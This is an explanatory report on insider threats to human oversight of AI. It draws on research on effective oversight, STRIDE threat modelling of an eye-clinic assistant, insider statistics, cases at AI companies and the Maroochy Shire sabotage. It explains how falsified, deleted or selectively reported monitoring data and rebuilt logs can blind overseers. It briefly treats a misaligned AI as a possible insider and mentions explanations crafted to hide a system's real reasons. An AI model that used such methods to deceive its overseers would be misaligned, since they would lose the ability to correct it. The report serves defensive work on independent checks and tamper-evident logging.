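# Insider Threats to Human Oversight of AI Systems

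## What does an overseer need, and who counts as an insider?

Human oversight of AI means giving people the job of watching an AI system and the authority to change what it does. It can take place at any stage of a system's life, but the term usually refers to oversight while the system is in use. An overseer is a person assigned to watch the system during that time and step in when it creates a risk. Examples can include a doctor who checks a suggested diagnosis, a judge who reads a computed risk score, and an operator who supervises driverless vehicles.

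Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) describe the evidence on how well people oversee AI as mixed. People sometimes rely too heavily on a machine that is usually right, which researchers call automation bias, and sometimes overrule a machine when it is correct.

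That debate is mostly about unintentional failure. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) examines deliberate attempts to make oversight fail, and part of it concerns people who already work for the organisation.

### The four conditions

Sterz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers in Germany, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They name and define four requirements that a person must meet to reduce a risk reliably. She must have some action open to her that would avert the risk, and she must be able to go through with it. She must also know that the risk is coming and which action would help, and she must want to help.

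Causal power is the ability to establish "a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world", which for an overseer means being able to take an action that changes the system or its effects. How much power is enough depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough for the overseer to be able to disregard the ranking and report the fault to the supplier. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give influence, such as a broken stop button or actions that the overseer's workplace always ignores.

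Epistemic access means that overseers have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". An overseer needs a fair idea of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. She can be unsure about a lot, as long as she knows enough to choose the right action.

A person has self-control when she can choose any course of action open to her and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep, intoxication or a seizure can remove it, and so can a job so dull that no normal person could keep paying attention. Ditz and colleagues also include threats, because someone else then directs what the overseer does.

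An overseer has fitting intentions when she wants to reduce the risks she is assigned to watch for, while giving due weight to other interests, such as those of the system's users. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He has knowledge, power and self-control, but uses them to make matters worse. The AI Act barely addresses intentions, since it mostly regulates conduct rather than motives. It covers the other three conditions more directly, for instance through provisions for halting the system and helping overseers interpret its output.

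According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold. They add that effectiveness comes in degrees. Calling an overseer effective means that she is effective enough for her task, and they leave open how much is enough in each case. They keep words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" vague on purpose, so that the same definition can apply on a factory floor and in a courtroom. They present this definition as one workable account among several possible ones.

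Because the definition requires all four conditions at once, an attacker has to break only one of them. A clinic could employ alert, well-meaning doctors with full authority to overrule a diagnostic program, and their oversight would still be ineffective if the figures on their screens were false. Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so they can describe effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this account, an overseer who is deprived of knowledge or power is no longer responsible for the harm she fails to prevent, but whoever deprived her of it, knowing what would follow, is. An organisation that still treats her as the safeguard therefore assigns responsibility to the wrong person.

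### Who is an insider?

An insider is a person whose job or contract gives them trusted access to an organisation's systems, records, rules or staff. This definition covers nearly everyone at work and does not imply wrongdoing. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) used to reserve the word for people who exploited their access, or meant to, for unauthorised purposes. In May 2023 it widened the term to anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to the organisation's resources or knowledge of them, and it now uses "insider threat" for insiders who intend harm or are likely to cause it. The American cybersecurity agency CISA defines an insider in almost the same words in *Defining Insider Threats*. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) keeps the older sense, defining an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways.

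A malicious insider uses trusted access to cause harm on purpose, for their own ends or someone else's. CISA gives personal gain and grievance as the usual motives, with grievances often arising from a missed promotion or a dismissal. Some malicious insiders work with an outside group, such as criminals who recruit an employee to help with fraud.

Coerced insiders do harm because somebody is threatening them. They may know exactly what they are doing and wish they could stop. Martin and Mercer treat coercion as an external influence and keep it separate from whether the act was deliberate. That seems right, because a technician who deletes a warning after a gang threatens his family acts deliberately, but an employer who looks for resentment or greed will not learn why he did it.

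Careless insiders mean no harm. CISA separates negligence, where a person knows the rules but ignores them, from accident, where a person makes a mistake. *Malicious Insider Threats*, an overview in the University of Nebraska at Omaha's repository, says the difference matters to managers because better training or procedures may prevent honest mistakes, while making people more engaged in their work may reduce negligence. In *New Zealand's Security Threat Environment*, the country's intelligence service describes a "spectrum of intent" and advises organisations to plan for all of it.

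An infiltrated insider joins an organisation in order to damage it or to serve somebody who wants to. According to Martin and Mercer, most known insiders who did harm turned malicious only after joining. Infiltration still matters for oversight, because an infiltrator may apply for the job of overseer. Ditz and colleagues mention a malicious actor hired as an overseer as the extreme case of unfitting intentions.

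The overseer often can't see these differences. A missing alert looks the same whether a colleague removed it out of spite, under threat or by accident. Martin and Mercer distinguish insiders from outside attackers by three advantages: insiders have legitimate access, know how the organisation and its security work, and may have authority over other people. That authority matters a great deal here because the insider may be the overseer's boss.

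### Six ways to damage oversight

Jonas Ditz, Veronika Lazar and three of their co-authors work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The other two are at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Freiburg, and both also worked on the definition by Sterz and colleagues. The group treats the four conditions as things to protect and looks for ways an attacker could damage them. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment or count of real incidents, so it can show that a weakness is possible but not how often anyone exploits it.

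In the first version, from September 2025, Ditz and colleagues name six ways insiders can damage three of the conditions. The table lists them and the effect each would have on an overseer under the definitions above. "Monitoring data" covers the logs, alerts, scores and reports that show how the system is behaving. A "response policy" is the organisation's rules on what an overseer may or must do after finding a problem.

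| Condition | What the insider does | What happens to the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic access | Falsifies monitoring data | She sees a system that behaves differently from the real one |
| Epistemic access | Alters documentation | She misjudges what the system can do, where it fails or how to intervene |
| Causal power | Changes the response policy | She finds the problem but may not act on it, or may not act in time |
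| Causal power | Leaves the oversight team understaffed | Too few people are present to step in when it counts |
| Fitting intentions | Sets harmful incentives | Letting a risk pass serves her better than stopping it |
| Fitting intentions | Creates a culture of fear | She comes to care more about staying out of trouble than about reducing risk |

The table omits self-control because the first version covers coercion under a separate heading, as it does bribery. This division makes sense because a stranger with no connection to the organisation can threaten an overseer with the loss of something she fears losing. The acts in the table require a role inside the organisation, such as keeping the logs, writing the policy, filling the posts or deciding on the bonuses. The two categories can still overlap, since coercion is a method that insiders can use too. For example, a manager who tells a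 doctor that she will lose her job if she overrules the machine again is an insider coercing an overseer.

The table assigns each act to the condition it most obviously damages, but one act can damage several. Understaffing, for example, tires people out, and Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion among the things that weaken self-control, epistemic access and fitting intentions. Understaffing is also likely to create time pressure, which can damage both epistemic access and causal power.

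### The revised analysis and the retinal-scan assistant

Ditz and colleagues later rewrote the paper around threat modelling, a standard procedure in computer security. The analyst diagrams the system's parts and the data that flows between them, marks the points where data passes between parties with different rights, and asks what an attacker could do at each one.

In the paper's diagram, users send inputs to the AI system and receive its outputs. The system sends information about its operation to the overseers, who can intervene in it. Overseers also receive reports from users and have their own software to help them interpret what they see. They report to a "superior", meaning the organisation's management, which gives them instructions. An external advisory board supplies guidelines. The paper assigns these parties five levels of privilege: advisory board, user, AI system, overseer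 and superior. Privilege here includes the right to intervene as well as the usual rights to read, write or run software, so an overseer ranks above the AI system and a superior above the overseer.

The appendix applies the diagram to an eye clinic. An optical coherence tomography scanner takes cross-sectional images of a patient's retina. An AI assistant looks for common conditions such as diabetic retinopathy and age-related macular degeneration, tells one retinal disease from another, suggests a diagnosis and recommends treatment. The clinic's doctors are the overseers. They see the assistant's findings on the severity and location of disease, can call up further images and explanations, and get information that does not come from the machine by talking to the patient.

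The doctors answer to a medical director, or in some clinics a chief physician, who supervises their professional work, and to a business director, who runs the operation and its finances. In a small clinic, one person may hold both posts. Outside bodies issue guidelines on diagnosis and treatment, some of which are binding.

This arrangement has a weakness even without an attack, because the doctors who oversee the assistant also use it to reach their own diagnoses. Ditz and colleagues point out that a doctor might neglect her oversight when doing it properly would expose her own medical error. They recommend several layers of oversight, so that no one party holds all the power.

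The revision uses STRIDE to find threats. STRIDE is a checklist named after the initials of its six categories, and Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) described it for Microsoft in *The Threats To Our Products*. The middle column below follows the definitions in Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework*, and the last column gives the conditions that Ditz and colleagues consider at risk.

| Category | Meaning | Conditions at risk |
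|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | Self-control |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | Epistemic access |
| Repudiation | Disclaiming responsibility for something one has done | All four |
| Information disclosure | Seeing data without permission | None of the four; the harm is to confidentiality |
| Denial of service | Overwhelming a system so that its rightful users cannot use it | Epistemic access, causal power |
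| Elevation of privilege | Having permissions one should not have | Causal power |

Some of these pairings fit only loosely. The revision counts a stolen password as a loss of self-control because the thief's actions then look like the overseer's. But under Sterz and colleagues' definition, the doctor whose password was stolen has as much self-control as before. The revision lists bribed and coerced overseers under repudiation because they may carry out forbidden operations and then hide the traces. It also treats a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its users did not intend, as a possible insider, which is a separate problem from people with trusted access.

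The checklist works best for tampering. Falsified monitoring data is a plain case, as is a manual that someone has altered without permission. Microsoft's *The STRIDE Threat Model* describes tampering as the "malicious modification of data" and includes both stored records and data moving between two computers. The revised paper lists the overseers' own software and every data flow in its diagram as open to tampering. An analyst who checked each data flow in the eye clinic would very probably ask who can change the numbers the doctors see.

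The same analyst could easily miss the medical director. Suppose she requires a second consultant to sign the form before any doctor may overrule the assistant, knowing that a second consultant is rarely in the building. The rule takes away much of the doctors' causal power, but it fits none of the six categories. She has not pretended to be anyone else, and she has changed nothing without authorisation, because setting such rules is her job. She signed the document and will happily confirm that she did. She has read no secret files, flooded no server and gained no new permissions.

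The cause is that the checklist is designed to catch people who exceed their authority. Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) defines tampering as "the unauthorized ability to change something", and elevation of privilege likewise means gaining rights one shouldn't have. The medical director misuses authority she already has. To call her rule an attack, an analyst would have to know why she made it, or at least how it affects the doctors, and a data-flow diagram shows neither. The revised paper lists access by superiors as a way into the oversight system, but the threat it names there is spoofing, which would cover someone posing as the director but not the director herself.

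One could stretch the categories to cover these cases, but people sort threats to find remedies, and the listed remedies may not fit. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* calls the scheme "not a rigorous classification mechanism", so some stretching is reasonable. *Threat Modeling*, also from Microsoft, defines integrity as change made "in appropriate ways by appropriate people", and a bad rule from a legitimate manager would fail the first half of that definition. Leaving the business director's two vacant posts unfilled has much the same effect as denial of service, since oversight is unavailable when patients need it. But the remedies the revised paper lists against denial of service are network management and intrusion detection, and neither would fill the posts.

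The revision therefore offers a method that a security team can apply to a real system, but it drops half of the original list. Policy changes, understaffing and workplace culture no longer appear as threats in their own right. Ditz and colleagues, who call their lists a starting point, do return to working conditions and misaligned incentives in their discussion, as causes of "counterproductive behavior" that future research should examine. Their concern there is that an outside attacker might exploit a dissatisfied employee, and they do not consider a manager who causes the dissatisfaction on purpose. All six worked examples in the eye-clinic appendix feature outside attackers, several of them posing as patients. The appendix mentions staff shortages once, as a reason why a visitor may be alone in a room with a computer.

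## How often do insiders do harm, and what has happened at AI companies?

Most of what researchers know about harmful insiders comes from cases of fraud, theft and leaked data. Few of these cases involve AI oversight, but they give some idea of who does harm and how it is discovered.

### Insiders in general

Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), the predecessor of NPSA, collected cases of insider harm for its 2013 Insider Data Collection Study. NPSA's *Personnel Security*, a short guide for employers, draws on that study to warn about employees who had no malicious intent when they joined but whose loyalties changed later. Martin and Mercer describe most known cases the same way, so vetting people only when they apply can't be enough.

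CPNI's *Insider Misuse of IT Systems* sorts most cases of computer misuse into five groups: helping outsiders break into a network, taking out sensitive information, illegal lookups and process corruption, sabotage, and fraud. Sabotage and process corruption come closest to an attack on oversight. CPNI also cites a 2013 survey by the accounting firm PwC, in which 6% of 662 respondents reported at least one case of sabotage of systems or data.

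The CERT division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute collects American insider cases. Its *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) covers about 1,100 malicious insiders who committed fraud, sabotage, theft of intellectual property or misuse. CERT used only cases with public information and left out any that a court dismissed or the parties settled. Most went through federal criminal courts. The figures therefore don't include saboteurs whose employers quietly fired them.

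CERT's chart of who worked with whom adds up to 1,105 insiders: 683 acted alone, 61 worked only with colleagues, 238 worked with at least one outsider, and 123 are listed as unknown. Outsiders recruited or induced 157 insiders (14.0%, according to CERT).

Only 51 insiders, or 4.6%, showed signs of being disgruntled, but 34 of those 51 committed IT sabotage. The 4.6% may well be too low, since court files don't always record how someone felt about their job. This pattern matters for oversight because deleting warnings or damaging a log is closer to sabotage than to fraud. An organisation that looks only for employees with money troubles could miss the person most likely to tamper with warnings or logs.

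### Is infiltration the usual route?

Most known insiders already worked for the organisation when they turned against it. In the first version of their paper, Ditz and colleagues describe insider threats as scenarios in which "malicious actors infiltrate the organization they intend to compromise", which, taken literally, excludes these people. CPNI (2021), in guidance written for the pandemic, lists several concerns, including people who join in order to do harm, employees whom a third party coerces or recruits, employees who act on their own initiative, and former employees who act after leaving.

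Ditz and colleagues also mention bribery, coercion and disgruntled employees, so they may be using "infiltrate" more loosely, to include getting in through someone who already works there. CERT's figures don't support that as a general description either. Outsiders were involved in 21.3% of its cases, and the share would rise only to about a third if they were also involved in every case where their involvement is unknown. But CERT's four categories don't include espionage for a foreign state, in which outside recruiters probably play a larger part.

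How an organisation defines an insider affects what it prepares for. If a hospital thinks of insiders as infiltrators, it will check new recruits and guard its network. Neither measure would do much to stop a long-serving technician who acts alone or a director protecting a bonus.

### What breach statistics count

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) has a much larger sample, covering more than 31,000 security incidents from late 2024 to late 2025, including over 22,000 confirmed data breaches, in 145 countries. Almost a hundred contributors supplied the data, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers, but the data are not a random sample of organisations.

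Internal actors appeared in 12% of breaches, down from 18% the year before, according to SpyCloud's *Top Takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). Verizon's category of privilege misuse, the misuse of legitimate access, fell from 7% to 3%. Mistakes probably account for most of the gap between 12% and 3%, since Verizon's examples of people behind a breach include an employee who leaves sensitive documents in a seat pocket.

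The internal share was 22% in education, 19% in healthcare, 12% in finance and 5% in manufacturing. Verizon describes staff mistakes as a chronic source of breaches in healthcare. It also warns that different reporting rules and sample sizes can affect comparisons between industries.

Insiders' share of breaches can fall even if the number of harmful insiders stays the same or rises, as long as attacks from outside grow quickly enough. Verizon had never examined so many breaches in one report, and ransomware featured in 48% of them.

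The definition of a breach is a bigger problem for anyone interested in oversight, because Verizon counts an event as a breach only when it confirms that data reached an unauthorised party. If a technician at the eye clinic deleted a week of warnings from the doctors' screens without exposing any patient data, it would not be a breach and the 12% figure could not include it. It would count as an incident, because Verizon's definition of an incident includes damage to the integrity of information. The medical director's rule about second signatures might not even count as an incident, since it alters no data.

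### Stolen secrets and a hidden recorder

The best-established case at an AI company is a theft. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee, as Reuters reported in The Indian Express. He had faced charges since March 2024 of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. Copying a document does not change the system it describes, so the people overseeing Google's AI would still have had the same information and the same power to step in.

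The OpenAI case is more recent, and its central allegations are still unproven. On 30 September 2026 the company's security team found a thumb-sized recording device behind a television in a San Francisco conference room that executives used for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with illegally using a device to intercept oral communications. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026).

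In the complaint, described in the L.A. Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026), prosecutors allege that the engineer had no authority to enter the room and had asked an internal tool where company leaders met. They also cite questions about building and hiding a recorder, sent from a chatbot account associated with his wife. After the discovery, a newly installed camera allegedly filmed him checking behind the television. Engadget adds that security staff found a second device on 5 October, in a bag that also held his wallet and ID.

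The room had no camera at the time, so there is no footage of anyone planting the first device. OpenAI's investigators recovered no files from the device's memory card, so the public evidence does not establish that it recorded any meetings. The company says it has no indication that the engineer improperly accessed or took source code, customer data or model weights (the numerical values that determine how a model behaves).

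His motive is also in dispute. According to the court filing, as reported by The Indian Express, he used an internal AI tool to look up which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Reuters reports that a member of the Saudi royal family was often in touch with him and wanted to hire him for an AI startup in Saudi Arabia. His lawyer says the allegations are "wholly out of character" and points out that prosecutors have charged him under a recording law, not as a foreign agent. A conviction on that charge would not by itself show whether he acted for himself or someone else, or whether he already had a plan when OpenAI hired him in July 2025, so the case can't be counted as infiltration.

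Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* cites the Justice Department as saying that people in the room regularly discussed research, product plans and business opportunities. If the device worked, it put secrets at risk and might have recorded what executives knew about a faulty system, but it could not have altered the information they had.

### How much could employees reach?

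The arrest drew attention to how much OpenAI's staff could see. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to its code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. This was because OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository. Some staff had raised security concerns with management before ChatGPT launched in late 2022.

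OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains only some of its code and not the model weights.

In a complaint more relevant to oversight, three people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and nobody consistently tested the changes for security problems. The three people were worried about attacks from outside, but a malicious insider could exploit the same weakness. Someone who can alter a testing tool may be able to alter what testers learn about the model.

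Reuters does not report that anyone did this at OpenAI. The company says it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. One of Reuters' sources said a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure in August 2026.

Wide internal access also helps outsiders who break in. Hacktron AI, a cybersecurity firm, said three of its researchers broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees in July and reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. In 2023 a hacker took details about OpenAI's GPT-4 model. OpenAI said this intruder reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, but those channels could still have held important information. In late October 2026 another security firm, Cathedral Systems, said it had entered Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive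 model details. Anthropic said the data included some business contact information and basic account records.

These intruders gained some of the access an insider has, but nobody had entrusted them with it, so they were not insiders in the sense used here. A security team looking at its logs might at first see only an employee's account opening files.

### Changes to a model

Two other cases concern models rather than secrets. In 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, accused an intern of sabotaging model training. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reported in February and May 2025 that its chatbot, Grok, had been given unauthorised changes to its instructions. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, which have an interest in blaming one person for a failure of their controls. An unauthorised change also does not prove malice, because an employee may skip an approval step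 while trying to fix something.

Oversight could also suffer if someone changed a live chatbot's instructions without telling the overseers, who would then be judging its behaviour against instructions it no longer had. This would reduce their epistemic access until they noticed the change, even if the person who made it wasn't thinking about them.

The table sorts the insider cases by what the person harmed or allegedly tried to harm.

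| What was harmed | Case | How much is established |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets | Former Google employee | A jury convicted him in January 2026 |
| Secrets | OpenAI recording device | Prosecutors charged an engineer in October 2026; investigators recovered no recordings |
| The model | ByteDance intern | The company accused him of sabotage |
| The model | Changes to Grok's instructions | xAI called the changes unauthorised; this does not prove malice |
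| Oversight itself | None of the cases above | No proven attack |

### Why there is no reliable rate

The last row doesn't show that insiders leave oversight alone, because the number of attacks on record depends on how many take place, what share of them people notice, and what share of those become public. Ten recorded attacks could mean that 20 took place and half became public, or that 1,000 took place and only 1% did. Nobody knows these shares for attacks on oversight, so the recorded number is very weak evidence of the true one.

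These attacks probably come to light less often than thefts do. Stolen documents may turn up at a competitor, and someone can find a recorder behind a television. But an overseer who is fooled by falsified monitoring data believes that everything is normal, so she has no reason to report anything. If a patient is later harmed, the clinic may well blame the AI system or the doctor.

People also fail to report things they do notice. In *Economic Espionage*, the American research organisation MITRE describes testing this at a medium-sized company in 2020. Its psychologists, posing as a recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary, sent 300 randomly chosen employees three LinkedIn messages, each more blatant than the last. They based the messages on ones that real adversaries had used. They then invited both those who reported the messages and those who did not to an interview, to find out why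 employees stay silent.

A suspicious message from a stranger should be fairly easy to report, because the employee has the evidence in writing and owes the sender nothing. An overseer who suspects a colleague of removing an alert will find it harder, because he may have made an honest mistake and she may have to work with him the next day. If she does report him, her employer may handle the matter privately, and then it will not appear in a collection like CERT's.

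A rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of AI systems under human oversight or the number of people who could interfere with that oversight. Verizon's 12% is a share of known breaches, so it does not give the chance that an insider will cause a breach at a particular hospital in a given year, let alone interfere with the doctors who oversee the hospital's software.

To estimate that chance, researchers would have to choose a sample of overseen systems without knowing whether anything had gone wrong with them. They would then have to compare what the overseers saw with records that the people running each system could not alter.

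## How can falsified monitoring data mislead an overseer?

An overseer rarely observes an AI system directly. She relies on information that has passed through several steps. In the eye clinic, the assistant analyses a scan and produces a finding. Software logs the time, input and output. Other software uses the log to calculate scores, such as how often the doctors disagree with the assistant, and raises an alert when a score passes a set limit. A dashboard or weekly report then shows the doctors some of this information.

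At each step somebody decides what to pass on. An engineer chooses which events the log records, an administrator looks after the stored files, an analyst sets the limits for alerts, and a manager may edit the weekly report. The step at which someone interferes affects whether an overseer can discover it. If the manager leaves a bad week out of the report, a doctor who asks for the log can still find it there. But if the software never recorded the bad week, she won't find it even if she reads the whole log.

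False monitoring data will probably also lead an overseer's own software to give her bad advice, even if nobody has tampered with that software. Ditz and colleagues also mention attacks on the explanations that some AI systems give for their decisions. These attacks can use a plausible account to hide the real reasons.

### Missing, altered and selected data

Missing data does little harm to an overseer's judgment if she can see that it is missing. If a screen reads "no data since 14:00", she knows to investigate. But if the dashboard looks the same whether there were no alerts or the alerts never arrived, she will take the lack of alerts as good news. A common remedy is to have the system send a regular signal even when all is well, so that she can treat a missing signal as a warning.

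Falsified data can mislead an overseer even when her reasoning is sound. If someone has falsely raised the assistant's accuracy score, she will trust findings she would otherwise check. Data can also be altered to make a system look worse than it is. A false alarm may make her overrule a correct diagnosis or switch off a healthy system, and after enough false alarms she may stop responding to real ones.

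Selectively reported data can mislead an overseer even when every figure is true. Suppose a clinic's AI assistant is wrong about 1% of scans from the new scanner and 11% of scans from the old one, which takes a tenth of all scans. A report that gives only the overall error rate of 2% is accurate, and a doctor who checks it against the log will find that it matches. But she won't learn that patients on the old scanner are eleven times as likely to get a wrong result. It is also hard to show that anyone meant to mislead her, since every report leaves something out.

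### Why a false picture can be worse than none

A doctor with a false reading on her screen is as uninformed as one with a blank screen, but she doesn't know it. She feels sure of herself, so she has no reason to look further.

Suppose that a fault is present on 2% of the occasions when a doctor looks at the monitor. An honest monitor catches 95% of faults and raises a false alarm on 5% of the occasions when nothing is wrong. Out of 100,000 readings, 2,000 coincide with a fault, and the monitor misses 100 of them. The other 98,000 don't, and the monitor correctly reads clear on 93,100 of those. The doctor therefore sees 93,200 clear readings, of which 100 hide a fault:

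100 ÷ 93,200 ≈ 0.11%

A clear reading from a monitor that hasn't been tampered with thus lowers the probability of a fault from 2% to about 0.11%. Suppose an insider has rigged the feed to always read clear. The reading no longer depends on the system, so the probability of a fault is still 2%, about 19 times what the doctor believes. If she inspects the system whenever she thinks the risk exceeds 1%, the false reading prevents an inspection she would have made with no reading at all.

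A doctor who suspected some falsification would do only slightly better. If she assumed that 1% of readings were falsified to read clear, whether or not there was a fault, she would expect 93,268 of 100,000 readings to be clear and 119 of those to hide a fault. Her estimate of the chance that a clear reading hides a fault would rise only from 0.11% to 0.13%. For it to reach 1%, she would have to believe that about 45% of all readings were falsified, and the monitor would then be of little use to her.

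An overseer's suspicion affects her estimate more if she thinks insiders falsify readings only to hide faults. If the same 1% of readings are falsified, but all of them hide faults, then half of all faults are deliberately hidden, and she would estimate about a 1.1% chance of a fault after a clear reading. But this figure averages over honest and false readings, so she can't use it to tell which kind she has.

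An overseer may be able to spot a falsified feed by its lack of alarms. If no one had falsified the feed in this example, the monitor would raise an alarm on 6.8% of readings, and most of those alarms would be false. If readings are independent of each other, the chance of 50 clear readings in a row is only about 3%, so a feed that never raises an alarm should worry the overseer. This check is weaker when real monitors raise fewer false alarms, and it doesn't help when someone alters the feed only now and then.

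She would learn more from an independent channel, one that the person who controls the main feed cannot alter. Suppose she has a second monitor that is just as accurate and whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. During a fault it raises an alarm 95% of the time, whatever the insider has done to the main feed. If the main feed reads clear and the second monitor raises an alarm, the two readings cancel out and her estimate returns to 2%, which is high enough for her to inspect the system under her own rule. If she repeats the second check and gets another alarm, the estimate rises to about 28%, assuming the errors in the two checks are also unrelated.

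### Checking outputs at random

A second monitor may cost too much, but the clinic can get some of the same benefit by checking a random sample of the assistant's outputs. If 2% of outputs are wrong, the chance that 150 randomly chosen outputs are all correct is 0.98^150, or about 4.8%. Checking 150 outputs therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

Finding rarer errors requires larger samples. If only 0.5% of outputs are wrong, 150 checks have about a 53% chance of finding an error, and the clinic would need about 600 checks to restore the chance to 95%. The calculation also assumes that the checker recognises every error she sees. If she recognises only half of them, the chance of finding one among 150 outputs at the original error rate falls from 95% to about 78%.

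The choice of sample matters as much as its size. If the person who controls the main feed also picks the 150 cases, or supplies the list from which someone else picks them, the check is not independent. The clinic should draw the scans from the scanner's own archive and give them to a doctor who hasn't seen the assistant's findings. One error proves little, because even a good system makes some, so the clinic should compare the error rate in the sample with the rate on the dashboard. If the dashboard shows an error rate of 0.1% and the doctor finds six errors in 150 scans, the dashboard is almost certainly wrong, though the cause could be a software bug rather than falsification.

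### The Maroochy Shire sewage case

In one well-documented case, someone interfered with what operators saw on a sewage network in Queensland, Australia, which was automated but used no AI. In 2000 the Maroochy Shire Council had 142 pumping stations. Each had a small computer that sent alarms and other data to a central computer by radio and received instructions to start or stop the pumps.

Hunter Watertech, a contractor, had installed the equipment. Its site supervisor, Vitek Boden, resigned in December 1999 after a disagreement with the firm, and in January 2000 the council turned him down for a job. He had never worked for the council and by then no longer had trusted access, so he was strictly a former insider. Abrams and Weiss still call him the "ultimate insider" in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* because he knew the system so well. He drove around the district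 with a laptop, a radio and one of Hunter Watertech's pump computers, and sent commands to the pumping stations.

The new sewerage control system seemed faulty to its operators. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Insider Attack on the Maroochy Shire Sewerage Control System in 2000* (2022), the problems began in late January. Pumps ran continuously or switched off without an alarm. Some alarms went off for no reason and others never reached the central computer, which also lost contact with some stations. Idaho National Laboratory explains that missing alarms let operators believe a process is running normally, while false alarms distract them from the real problem.

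The council called Hunter Watertech back. The company's engineers reinstalled the software and checked the system, and operators inspected pipes and valves, but nothing helped. The system kept no log, so the engineers had little evidence beyond simple messages such as "pump running". Abrams and Weiss report that the council's engineer in charge of water and sewage later said it was easier at first to blame installation errors. This was a reasonable guess about new equipment, but it probably delayed the discovery of the real cause.

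In early February Hunter Watertech began recording all the radio traffic. Its investigator noticed that the false messages seemed to come from pumping station 14. He went there and found the station working properly, with no sign of tampering. He then changed its number to 3, so any further message from "station 14" had to be false, and such messages kept coming. Besides this test, he had used two sources that the intruder could not alter, the station itself and a recording of the radio traffic.

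On 16 March, after nearly two months of faults, the engineers confirmed that a person was causing them, but this didn't give them back control. The intruder switched to another station's number and briefly shut the investigator out of the network. The council sent workers to run the pumps by hand, but on 26 March a station overflowed. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage escaped, polluting more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area before reaching a tidal canal. On 23 April Boden disabled alarms at four stations, and police stopped his car that night.

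The council spent A$176,000 on repairs, monitoring, clean-up and extra security, and Hunter Watertech reportedly spent more than A$500,000. Before late January the network had never recorded more than three or four faults a day, and the fault rate did not return to that level until October.

A jury found Boden guilty of using a restricted computer with intent to cause detriment or damage, among other offences, and he received two years in prison. Abrams and Weiss list his appeal as rejected, but Queensland Judgments, a database of court decisions, records that the Court of Appeal allowed it in part in May 2002, setting aside six convictions but leaving the sentence in place. The computer offences the jury found proved began around 28 February, so the verdict does not establish that he caused the faults in January.

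The recorded traffic left some questions about who had sent which messages. At the trial, Boden pointed to identical messages from three addresses on the same day as a sign that the system could produce them by itself. Two engineers testified that staff had generated the messages from two of the addresses while trying to repair the damage. Repair work can leave traces that look like an attack, which makes it harder for an investigator to reconstruct events.

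The Maroochy Shire case may also make falsified data look easier to discover than it would be with an AI system. Boden interfered with the pumps as well as the alarms, so the operators could see from the stopped pumps, and eventually a flood, that something was wrong. A patient whose retinal disease the assistant missed may not notice for months, and perhaps nobody will connect the missed diagnosis with the clinic's monitoring data.

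### How a tamper-evident log works

Hunter Watertech's recording was useful because Boden could not change it. But many insiders can access the stored logs of the systems they run. A tamper-evident log is built so that anyone who checks it can tell whether someone has changed it.

It relies on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, while changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find other data that would give the same result. The log uses hashes as follows:

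1. The software writes the first entry and calculates its hash.
2. It puts that hash into the second entry, along with the new event, and calculates the hash of the whole second entry.
3. It does the same for every later entry, so the latest hash depends on everything before it.
4. At regular intervals it sends the latest hash to someone outside the organisation's control, who keeps it with the date. This copy is a checkpoint.

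An auditor checks the log by recalculating every hash from the beginning and comparing the result with the checkpoint. If an administrator has changed entry 40 from "alert" to "clear", the recalculated hash of entry 40 no longer matches the one stored in entry 41.

The checkpoint is there because the administrator could also recalculate the rest of the chain. The rebuilt chain would look consistent, but its latest hash would differ from the one held outside. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a logging tool for AI-assisted work, concedes that anyone who controls the storage could rebuild the chain, and lists outside checkpoints as future work. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly notes that if an organisation runs its own log, even one that only allows new entries, outsiders still have to trust the organisation.

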